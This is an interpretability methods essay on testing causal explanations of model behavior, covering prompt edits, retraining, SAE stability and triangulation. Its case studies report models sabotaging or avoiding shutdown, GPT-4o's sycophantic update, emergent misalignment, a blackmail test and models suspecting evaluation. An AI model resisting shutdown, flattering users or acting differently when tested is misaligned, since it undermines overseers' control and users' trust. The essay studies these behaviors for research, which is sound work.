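Some behaviors change with almost any rewording. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine was "Sarah" until minor changes to the prompt made her "Anna". An investigator who tried only one edit would think she had found the cause of the name. CHIVE therefore gives another agent only a description of each edit's purpose, and that agent writes and tests its own version. About nine in ten effects replicate. As a simpler check, the investigator can also test several paraphrases that should make no difference. If these change the behavior's rate by 40 points, a 45-point change from the edit she is testing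 is weak evidence.

Sensitivity to wording isn't always noise, though. One user asked for a lighthearted comedy with a character who says "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the model wrote about psychological decline. It wrote a comedy when the line was "I love being accepted". The first phrase is a plausible cause because "hooked" suggests addiction.

Rare behaviors, which may include the ones developers worry about most, are much harder to investigate. CHIVE excludes anything that occurs in fewer than 30% of replies, and even a behavior at 30% can't fall by the 50 percentage points that the pipeline requires. If the essay assistant insulted students in 2% of its replies, a sample of 30 replies would contain no insults 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an edit that halves that rate, the investigator would need about 2,300 replies to each version of the prompt.

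The pipeline's largest filter removes causes that are too vague, such as a combination of story elements that tends to produce a certain name. For Gemma, CHIVE produced 4,433 testable claims of the form "this edit changes this behavior". Karvonen and colleagues removed the vague, unreproducible and confounded claims and balanced the numbers of true and false ones, which left 1,294. Their reference causes are therefore unusually clear-cut. An investigator who must explain one particular behavior can't switch to a behavior with a clearer cause, and may find that several features of the prompt each contribute a little.

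### An instruction with two readings

In 2025, researchers rewrote an instruction to decide between two explanations of why some models had sabotaged a shutdown. Palisade Research had given the models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might have been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which mattered more.

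For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar setup and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version. They counted the model as compliant only if it responded to the shutdown notice by immediately asking for the next problem.

| Version of the instructions | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown until the notice arrives | 7% |
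| Advance warning that a notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and the model should keep asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 episodes. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions, rather than a survival drive, explained the behavior in this setup, though it didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

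The threat of replacement was supposed to separate the explanations, since a model with a survival drive should resist more when the stakes rise. But the researchers added the threat to instructions that already produced 100% compliance, and a weak drive might not have overcome such clear orders. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test, because a small increase in resistance could have shown up there. Also, no failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

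The rewrite that raised compliance from 84% to 100% both ranked shutdown above the math problems and told the model how to comply. The researchers added the instructions because Gemini sometimes made no request at all, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Google DeepMind emphasizes the ranking, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) credits the explanation of how to shut down. The experiment can't show which explanation is right without a version that makes only one of the changes.

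Other results suggest that ranking alone may not always be enough. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites tests in which xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 67% of the time when the instruction said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Resistance varied with the clarity and strength of the instruction, and the models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

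A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the model might still reason that staying on helps it reach its goals, and that explicit orders might merely outweigh this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid a shutdown only because it would interrupt the current task, and that the results can be explained without a more general drive. Both accept the compliance rates but disagree about the model's reasoning, and editing the prompt can't settle that disagreement.

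### Looking for the cause in the training data

To test a claim about training, the investigator describes the suspect examples before she looks for them. For the essay assistant, these might be comparisons in which raters chose between a kind and a frank response to a weak essay. She then counts the comparisons and how often each kind of response won. Suppose she finds 2,000 of them among several million. If the kind response won 1,020, the raters hardly favored kindness. A very large dataset will contain some examples that fit almost any explanation, so she should also search for examples that would support rival explanations.

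If the raters did favor kindness, she has a plausible but untested cause. She can test it by changing the data and retraining. Removing the suspect comparisons also removes whatever else they taught the model, such as how to comment on an essay's structure, so correcting them is often a cleaner test. She could have teachers choose the better response in each pair and replace the raters' choices with theirs. She can then retrain from the version of the model that existed before this stage of training, which takes much less compute than training from scratch.

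She also needs a comparison model, trained the same way with an equal number of randomly chosen examples replaced by fresh judgments. Each version should be trained more than once if possible, because results vary by chance between runs. The teachers then count compliments in replies from all the models without knowing which model wrote which reply. If only the corrected models flatter less, the suspect comparisons contributed to the flattery. If nothing changes, the comparisons may be irrelevant, or other examples may teach the same habit.

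### The replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Anthropic first described this in its safety report on the model. In one case a distressed user wrote in English, late at night, about drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

The researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to the oracle, the model being studied represented the text as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. An SAE feature related to Russia became active at the same point. In five transcripts that each switched to a different language, the model seemed to represent that language long before using it. The safety report didn't name a cause in the training data.

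*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later studied the same behavior, Opus 4.6 answering in Russian, with a tool made of two language models. One writes a short text describing a set of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training favors texts that allow an accurate rebuild. The texts suggested that Opus 4.6 had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of another language. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka", the most obvious cue, wasn't necessary.

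The fixation made the researchers suspect that the training data contained prompts translated from other languages into English, with the responses left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. They later found training data that matched this description.

This check isn't circular. The tool suggested what to look for, but the data existed before anyone used the tool, and the researchers could have searched it and found nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report the next step, correcting the data and retraining, so they haven't shown that these examples produced the behavior, or that they were enough to produce it.

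The evidence for the cause came from searching the training data, and the tool may not have been needed to reach the hypothesis either. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. The malformed data appeared among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. Another Claude model judged which guesses matched, so the exact counts matter less than the finding that models could propose the cause from the behavior alone.

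A developer also can't assume that a behavior disappeared because of a change the developer made. Anthropic's report also describes how an early version of Opus 4.6, when given prompts in a certain format, sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment on Claude. The final version did this much less often, although Anthropic had done nothing to target the behavior. If Anthropic had removed some data between the two versions, the improvement would have seemed to show that the data caused the behavior. Training a comparison model without the correction protects against this mistake.

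### OpenAI's account of a flattering model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version.

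OpenAI's explanation changed within the week. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of May 2, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, lists several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Another was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

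This account has an advantage over most outside explanations because OpenAI knows what it changed. The comparison between the two versions is also good evidence that something in the update caused the behavior. But as with a prompt edit that changes several things at once, the comparison doesn't identify which change was responsible. The update included at least three kinds of change, and OpenAI suspected a combination, so one retrained model wouldn't be enough to separate their effects. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions. Testing each change alone could miss the cause, just as "max" alone and "min" alone produced few errors in Gemma. A change that looked beneficial on its own may also have increased flattery if nobody measured flattery when judging it.

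Secondary sources can present a developer's hypothesis as a conclusion. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI on the new reward signal and then states as fact that the system learned to optimize for pleasing customers immediately. That may be right, but OpenAI presents it as a possibility. Using the Georgetown version as the reference cause for an interpretability tool would treat that hypothesis as a test result.

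### When a vector chooses the data and grades the result

The training side avoids circular validation only if the tool stays out of the final measurement. Suppose the investigator has a direction $v$ that she believes represents flattery. She can use it to search the training data. For each training response $i$, she records the average activations $h_i$ and computes the score

$$s_i = v \cdot h_i$$

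She removes the 1% of responses with the highest scores, retrains the model and measures its average score on new essays. The score falls, and she concludes that the removed examples caused the flattery.

The score would probably fall even if $v$ had little to do with flattery. Suppose $v$ mostly responds to exclamation marks and a cheerful tone. The highest-scoring examples are then the cheerful ones, and a model retrained without them will sound more sober. Its average score might drop from 2.0 to 0.9 while the share of weak essays that receive undeserved praise only falls from 60% to 58%. The score can't reveal this problem, because the experiment uses the same vector to choose which data to remove and to measure whether removing it worked.

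An investigator can use $v$ to find suspect examples, but then has to measure the outcome without it, by having teachers count compliments in replies from three models: the original, one retrained without the high-scoring responses, and one retrained without an equal number of random responses. If the teachers find less flattery only in the model retrained without the high-scoring responses, those responses contributed to the flattery. The label on $v$ still needs its own test, because the responses may have mattered for some other property that $v$ detects rather than because they were flattering.

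The teachers should write their definition of undeserved praise before seeing anything the vector selected, or they may learn to look for exclamation marks themselves.

### Suspicion that the model doesn't express

Neither procedure can directly establish some of the causes that developers care about most. For example, a model might behave well in a safety test because it suspects it is being tested, but write nothing about that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check their tool's readings of such awareness against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes.

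Editing the prompt can come close to establishing the cause without the tool. The researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. In one, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just tested a compound in the lab. Their tool never detected more awareness of being tested on the rewritten prompts than on the originals, and often detected less, although several differences were within the noise. But a rewrite like this changes the question's tone, format and apparent purpose all at once, so if the model's behavior also changed, the investigator would know that something in the rewrite mattered, but not that suspicion was the reason.

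Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model asked afterward whether it was being tested may reread the conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't reached earlier, or may not answer honestly. Retraining the model without any documents about safety tests doesn't help much either, because the result would show what those documents taught the model in general, not what it suspected in one conversation.

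Sometimes a model does write down its suspicion, so the investigator can count how often it does. In 89% of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model expressed suspicion more often than the tool detected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the tool detected it less often because it read only 50 tokens from replies that were thousands of tokens long.

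Even if a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, that doesn't show it acted on the suspicion. Testing this would take an edit that removes the grounds for suspicion and changes nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues give unspoken awareness of a test as an example of a cause for which no clean counterfactual exists.

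## Choosing methods that fail for different reasons

When no clean experiment can establish a cause, an investigator can triangulate by testing a claim with several imperfect methods and checking whether they agree. Agreement helps only if the methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For the essay assistant, an SAE feature, a probe and a steering experiment might all identify flattery as the cause. But if all three used the same layer and transcripts, and the same language model interpreted the results, a single error could explain why they agree.

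### What it means to fail independently

Two methods fail independently if an error by one on a particular case doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ stand for methods A and B naming the wrong cause, then

$$P(E_B \mid E_A) = P(E_B)$$

Two methods that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar comparison for AI safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one whose weaknesses are common. By the same reasoning, an investigator who already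 has two ways of reading activations may learn more from a crude prompt edit than from an excellent third way of reading them.

Methods that have nothing in common can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two methods are each wrong on 5% of easy cases and 35% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Each is wrong 20% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in 6.25% of cases, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 31% of the time.

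Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make programs for aircraft and nuclear reactors more reliable by having several teams write separate versions of the same program and using the majority output. Some also proposed testing two versions on many inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. An investigator who accepts a cause because two methods identify it relies on the same reasoning.

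Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

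Six of the 27 programs never failed. In all, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. If the programs failed independently at those rates, the chance of eight failing on even one of the million inputs would be less than one in a billion, but eight did fail together on some inputs.

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The researchers suspected that even people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on hard parts, such as boundary conditions. They also describe an earlier experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three specifications, so any misunderstanding of the problem could have appeared in each.

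A second version may still be useful despite this result, because two programs that sometimes fail together may catch some of each other's errors. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment's hypothesis as concerning one aspect of the approach, the statistical independence of failures.

Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the arguments for it are too weak to accept without proof. Interpretability has less demanding reliability targets but far fewer cases with known causes to test on. An investigator usually can't measure how often two methods fail together, so she has to look at what each one depends on.

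### Listing what each method uses

For each method, the investigator lists the activations it reads or alters, the dictionary and the source of its labels, the prompts, the language model that judges the results, and the analyst who interprets them. She then marks every entry that appears in more than one list.

The table does this for a version of the essay assistant investigation in which the same language model writes the auto-labels and reads the replies. "Same" means the same entry as in the first row. The table has no column for the analyst because the investigator runs every method herself.

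| Method | Activations | Dictionary | Labels | Prompts | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Layer 20 | First SAE | Auto-labels | 100 transcripts | Writes the auto-labels |
| Second SAE, different seed | Same | Second SAE, same training text | New auto-labels | Same | Same |
| Probe | Same | None | Teachers' marks | Same | None |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Same, but altered | Same | Same | New essays | Same model counts compliments |
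| Prompt edits | None | None | None | Edited versions of the same | Same model counts compliments |
| Training-data removal | None | None | Description of suspect examples | New essays | Same model counts compliments |
| Model's stated reasons | None | None | None | Same | Same model sorts the reasons |

Four methods use layer 20. If the state that drives the praise forms at another layer, all four could find a related signal at layer 20 that has no influence on the reply. Six of the seven methods use the same judging model, including prompt edits and training-data removal, which otherwise share least with the SAE. If that model counts "You have clearly read the play" as a compliment, both of these methods will give wrong rates.

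For each shared entry, the investigator should write down a mistake it could cause in both methods. If she can't think of one, sharing that entry may be harmless. For example, the SAE, the probe and the prompt edits all start from the same 100 transcripts. If most weak essays in them come from first-year students, the SAE and the probe may both pick up the student's year instead of flattery. She can expose that mistake with a prompt edit that deletes the mention of the year, then check whether the praise continues.

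The methods can't be fully independent, because they all need a definition of undeserved praise. If that definition is bad, they will all explain the wrong behavior. Teachers could replace the language model as the judge, but then prompt edits and training-data removal would both depend on how the teachers interpret the definition.

Methods can also fail for the same reason when one analyst applies them all. An analyst who has already seen the label "flattering the author" may design prompt edits that remove reasons to flatter and never test whether the student's year matters. A colleague who hasn't seen the label could design the edits instead.

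A method that shares few of the SAE's weaknesses can still be unreliable. For example, a model's stated reasons can't confirm a cause if the model mentions it equally often whether or not it affected the answer, as Qwen3-8B does.

The methods must also test the same claim. The SAE measures an internal state and the edits change the prompt, so the investigator needs a claim that predicts both results, such as "mentioning effort activates a flattery state, which produces praise". If it is true, deleting the mention of effort should reduce both the feature's activity and the compliments.

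### Why a second SAE is a replication

A second SAE has its own dictionary, but it is usually only a partial check on the first. Researchers usually train both on the same activations and text and change only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. The second SAE can therefore reveal errors that come from those weights.

These errors are common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features across two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds the activations. They counted a pair as shared only if both directions gave the same pairing and each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

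Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

A feature can have a convincing label even when another SAE has no matching feature. One feature's auto-label described definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language, and the label scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The closest feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27. A good score for the label "flattering the author" therefore doesn't show that another SAE would contain a similar feature.

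Smaller dictionaries are usually more stable across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features five times and found that 93.3% of the features matched between runs on average. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches of 91.8% for 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. The largest SAEs also used twice as many features at a time, and Paulo and Belrose found that this reduces overlap too. These studies used different models and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable an SAE's features are across seeds as well as its reconstruction error.

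The second SAE may lack a feature from the first but still capture the information that feature carried. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

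The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions and were more often about word fragments or punctuation. Although the individual features didn't recur, as a group they covered much the same region of the activations in each SAE. Different SAEs seem to divide that region differently. If "flattering the author" is missing from a second SAE, the investigator has reason to doubt that this feature is a natural unit. She should check whether several features in the second SAE together cover the same direction before concluding that the feature reflects nothing in the model.

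If the feature appears in all 96 SAEs, its discovery wasn't an accident of initialization. But every SAE may have missed a more important state because their shared training text contained few conversations. The auto-labels may also all repeat the same mistake, because the same language model writes them from similar texts.

SAEs that seem independent can be linked by a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched features between adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

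Variants of one intervention have a similar limitation. One test might set a feature to zero and another might set it to its average value, but both rely on the model still working normally with altered activations. *Verdict Tier 4*, another page from Mechanistic Validity, treats two variants of activation swapping as closer to replication than triangulation, because both rest on the same assumptions about interventions.

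The strongest example of triangulation on this page is the research on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Researchers have examined what these heads attend to, what their weights compute, how they emerge during training and what ablating them does. If the ablation results were misleading, the analysis of the weights would still stand.

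Tests described as "triangulation" don't always combine methods with different weaknesses. *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) uses the word for a test of stability across languages. The test accepts a proposed circuit (a set of components that work together) if removing it weakens the behavior and copying its activations from another prompt transfers the behavior. Both effects must also hold when the same content appears in other languages or styles. This can reject a circuit that only detects French, for example. But every step alters activations, so a flaw in that kind of intervention could affect all the results.

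### One language model in several roles

Six methods in the table look fairly separate except that they all rely on the judging model. Using one company's model to write the labels and another's to count compliments reduces this shared dependence less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13%.

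After Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

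Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Answering multiple-choice questions also differs from deciding whether a label fits a reply. Still, the results make it risky to assume that two language models are independent just because they come from different companies.

Adding more judges may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

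Shared errors also distort scores when a model provides the reference answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated the less accurate models, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than the grading model, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the grading model had missed. A language model that supplies reference causes for an interpretability tool could likewise favor tools that make the same mistakes it does.

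The investigator can reduce this problem by asking the judge narrow yes/no questions, as CHIVE does. Narrow questions leave less room for a shared misconception than a broad question like "Is the reply flattering?" She should also have teachers mark a random sample of replies and compare their marks with the judge's separately for each method, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may make mistakes on the odd text that steering produces.

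### Agreement on one cause and disagreement on others

Two methods can also agree because both respond to a general property of the input. Suppose an SAE feature for "mentions effort" is active on emotional messages, and prompt edits change the assistant's praise most on those messages. The two methods will appear to agree about effort, but they might agree equally well about any other cause the investigator proposes.

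Psychologists have a check for this problem. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that researchers typically validate measures by looking for agreement between them. Their matrix also tests whether measures disagree where they should. Researchers measure at least two distinct traits with at least two methods, such as ratings by parents and by teachers (Lancaster University, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*). Parents' and teachers' ratings of a child's shyness should correlate more strongly than parents' ratings of shyness and teachers' ratings of intelligence.

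For the essay assistant, the traits could be two candidate causes of the praise, the student's mention of effort and the student's beginner status. For each of 60 essays, the investigator records the activity of one SAE feature per candidate and measures how much the praise falls when she removes that candidate from the prompt. The table shows invented correlations across the essays.

| | SAE: effort | SAE: beginner | Edits: effort |
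|---|---|---|---|
| SAE: beginner | 0.80 | | |
| Edits: effort | 0.35 | 0.30 | |
| Edits: beginner | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

These results don't show that either SAE feature tracks its own candidate. The two methods correlate at 0.35 for effort and 0.33 for being a beginner, but the SAE's effort feature predicts the beginner edits almost as well, at 0.32. This is probably because the SAE's two features, which correlate at 0.80, mostly measure the same thing. Correlations of about 0.6 for the same candidate and 0.1 for different ones would have been much better evidence.

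The investigator needs to choose rival causes that could plausibly be confused, because showing that a flattery feature differs from a chemistry feature proves little. She also has to avoid rivals that actually occur together, since high correlations between them would be correct. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that modern statistical versions of the multitrait-multimethod matrix often have trouble separating traits from methods. It updates the statistics but keeps the strengths of the original guidelines.

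### The persona features in emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to explain a behavior called emergent misalignment. Earlier work had found that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team showed that training on bad advice in other domains had the same effect. One model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

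They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the features' activity before and after the harmful training, using 44 test prompts. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they selected the ten that most increased misalignment when used to steer the original model. The strongest, feature 10, was active on texts that quote morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. They propose that GPT-4o learned such characters during its original training and that training on bad advice strengthens them.

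The paper offers several kinds of evidence, and not all of them support the same part of this explanation.

| Evidence | Needs the SAE? | Judge | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 10 is more active in misaligned models | Yes | GPT-4o scores the models | Internal state |
| Steering with feature 10 adds or reduces misalignment | For the direction | GPT-4o | Internal state |
| Steering with feature 10 makes bad advice more probable | For the direction | None | How training strengthens the state |
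| Feature 10 responds to texts about toxic characters | Yes | Researchers and o3 | The label |
| Feature 10 responds to prompts that ask for a rule-breaking persona | Yes | o3-mini sorts the prompts | The label |
| Retrained o3-mini mentions a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning | No | o3-mini | Personas in another model |
| Misalignment appears as the share of bad training data rises | No | GPT-4o | Training data |
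| Brief training on good data reverses it | No | GPT-4o | Training data |

The evidence about training data is strong and doesn't depend on the SAE. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. These experiments show that bad data produces the behavior, but they would give the same results even if no persona were involved.

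Evidence that an internal direction controls misalignment is also fairly strong. The SAE supplied the direction, but GPT-4o judged the steered model's answers, so the result could have contradicted the SAE. The measured effect on the original model may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose the features for their steering effect on the same test prompts. Subtracting the feature also reduced misalignment in models trained on insecure code and bad advice, which is a better test. Wang and colleagues also describe concurrent work that found a direction with similar steering effects without an SAE, by subtracting the average activations over aligned answers from those over misaligned ones.

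The label "persona" has less independent support, because both tests of it in the table use the feature's own activity. The test on persona prompts was still useful because it could have failed. Feature 10 separated persona prompts from other attempts to bypass the model's rules with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. But this shows what activates the feature, not that GPT-4o adopts a character when it recommends a bank robbery.

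The written reasoning is the only evidence of personas that doesn't rely on the SAE. It comes from o3-mini, a different model from GPT-4o, which the researchers trained by rewarding bad answers. A model may call itself a "bad boy" without that being the cause of its answers. The written reasoning makes the persona explanation more plausible, but GPT-4o might still work differently.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini also did most of the judging, so the investigation has the shared-judge problem from the essay assistant's table. Wang and colleagues reduced it by checking a sample of high-scoring answers by hand for every model they called misaligned. This would catch harmless answers that GPT-4o had marked as malicious, but not malicious answers that it had missed.

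They also found cases where the feature and the behavior didn't match. Feature 10 became more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero, and they treated this as an early warning. Some models trained on human-written data gave answers that GPT-4o marked as misaligned, but feature 10 was barely active, which they took as one sign of a different effect. Both interpretations may be right, and they had other evidence for the second, since these answers were often incoherent and even training on harmless data produced them. But if a mismatch in either direction counts as a warning or a separate phenomenon, feature 10 matches emergent misalignment partly by definition.

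Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later extended the explanation to the text that models learn from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), they used SAEs on four openly available models and found that harmful training strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and rule-breaking personas. They then traced the features that controlled misalignment to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

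Finding similar features in four other models is a valuable replication. But the search for documents used the SAE features, so its results aren't independent evidence of the behavior's origin. A wrong feature would also lead to documents that might look equally convincing. A stronger test would be to remove the stories about villains and retrain, with the same controls as for the essay assistant's training data.

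## Working out how much agreement between methods proves

When two methods have few weaknesses in common, an investigator still has to decide how much their agreement should change her mind. She can calculate this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the proposed cause is right divided by its probability if the cause is wrong.

Suppose the claim about the essay assistant is that mentioning effort activates a flattery state, which produces the praise. Before testing it, the researcher gives the claim a probability of 0.3, perhaps because three or four explanations seem about equally plausible. Suppose also that each method supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Support from one method then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

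Bayes' rule says how to combine this ratio with her starting belief. She converts the probability to odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, and multiplies:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Her starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Support from one method raises them to 1.71, a probability of 0.63. If the methods fail independently, their ratios multiply, so two supporting methods have a combined ratio of 16 and raise the probability to 0.87, and three have a combined ratio of 64 and raise it to 0.96.

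If she got the claim from an SAE's label, the 0.3 already reflects that label, so she can't also count the SAE as a supporting method.

### When the methods can fail together

Suppose that with probability $q$ something the two methods share, such as a biased set of transcripts, decides both answers at once. Otherwise each method reaches its own answer. Let $f$ be the chance that a method supports a false cause. Both methods then support a false cause with probability

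$$q f + (1-q) f^2 = f^2 + q f(1-f)$$

Here $q$ is also the correlation between the two answers. The same formula holds for a true cause, with $f$ replaced by $s$, the chance that a method supports a true one. The likelihood ratio when both methods support the claim is therefore

$$\frac{s^2 + q s(1-s)}{f^2 + q f(1-f)}$$

With $s = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the ratio is 0.72/0.12, or 6, compared with 16 for independent methods. The probability that the claim is true rises to only 0.72. At $q = 1$ the ratio is 4 and the probability is 0.63, the same as with one method, because the second always repeats the first.

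Nearly all of the loss in evidence comes from correlation on false causes. If the methods had a correlation of 0.5 only on false causes, the ratio would be 0.64/0.12, or 5.3. If they had that correlation only on true causes, it would be 0.72/0.04, or 18, which is slightly better than if the methods were independent. So the investigator should look hardest for anything that could make both methods give a positive result for a false cause.

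Adding more methods with the same weakness can make unanimous agreement less convincing. Suppose one shared weakness decides the answers of ten methods with probability 0.5, and all ten support the claim. The likelihood ratio is about 4.5 and the probability that the claim is true is 0.66, lower than the 0.72 from two such methods. Ten independent methods would all support a true cause only 11% of the time, so a unanimous result suggests that the shared weakness was at work. Real dependence is seldom this all-or-nothing, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But if ten imperfect methods never disagree, the investigator has a reason to check what they share.

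### When the methods disagree

If one method supports the claim and the other doesn't, the two results cancel in this example. The probability of that outcome is $s(1-s)(1-q)$ for a true cause and $f(1-f)(1-q)$ for a false one. Both equal $0.16(1-q)$, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the investigator's probability returns to 0.3. The correlation doesn't affect this ratio as long as it is below 1 and the same for true and false causes.

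The results cancel only because the two methods are equally good at recognizing true causes and rejecting false ones. Suppose instead that an SAE label supports 80% of true causes and 40% of false ones, because a loose label fits many things, while a prompt edit supports 90% of true causes and 10% of false ones. If the label supports the claim and the edit doesn't, the likelihood ratio is $2 \times 1/9$, and the probability falls to 0.09. If the edit supports the claim and the label doesn't, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises to 0.56. An equally weighted vote would count both cases as ties.

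When two methods disagree, one of them may be wrong. The investigator can look for a problem that would affect only one of them, such as an edit that also changed the message's tone, or an ablation that other components compensated for. Repeating both methods unchanged may just reproduce the disagreement.

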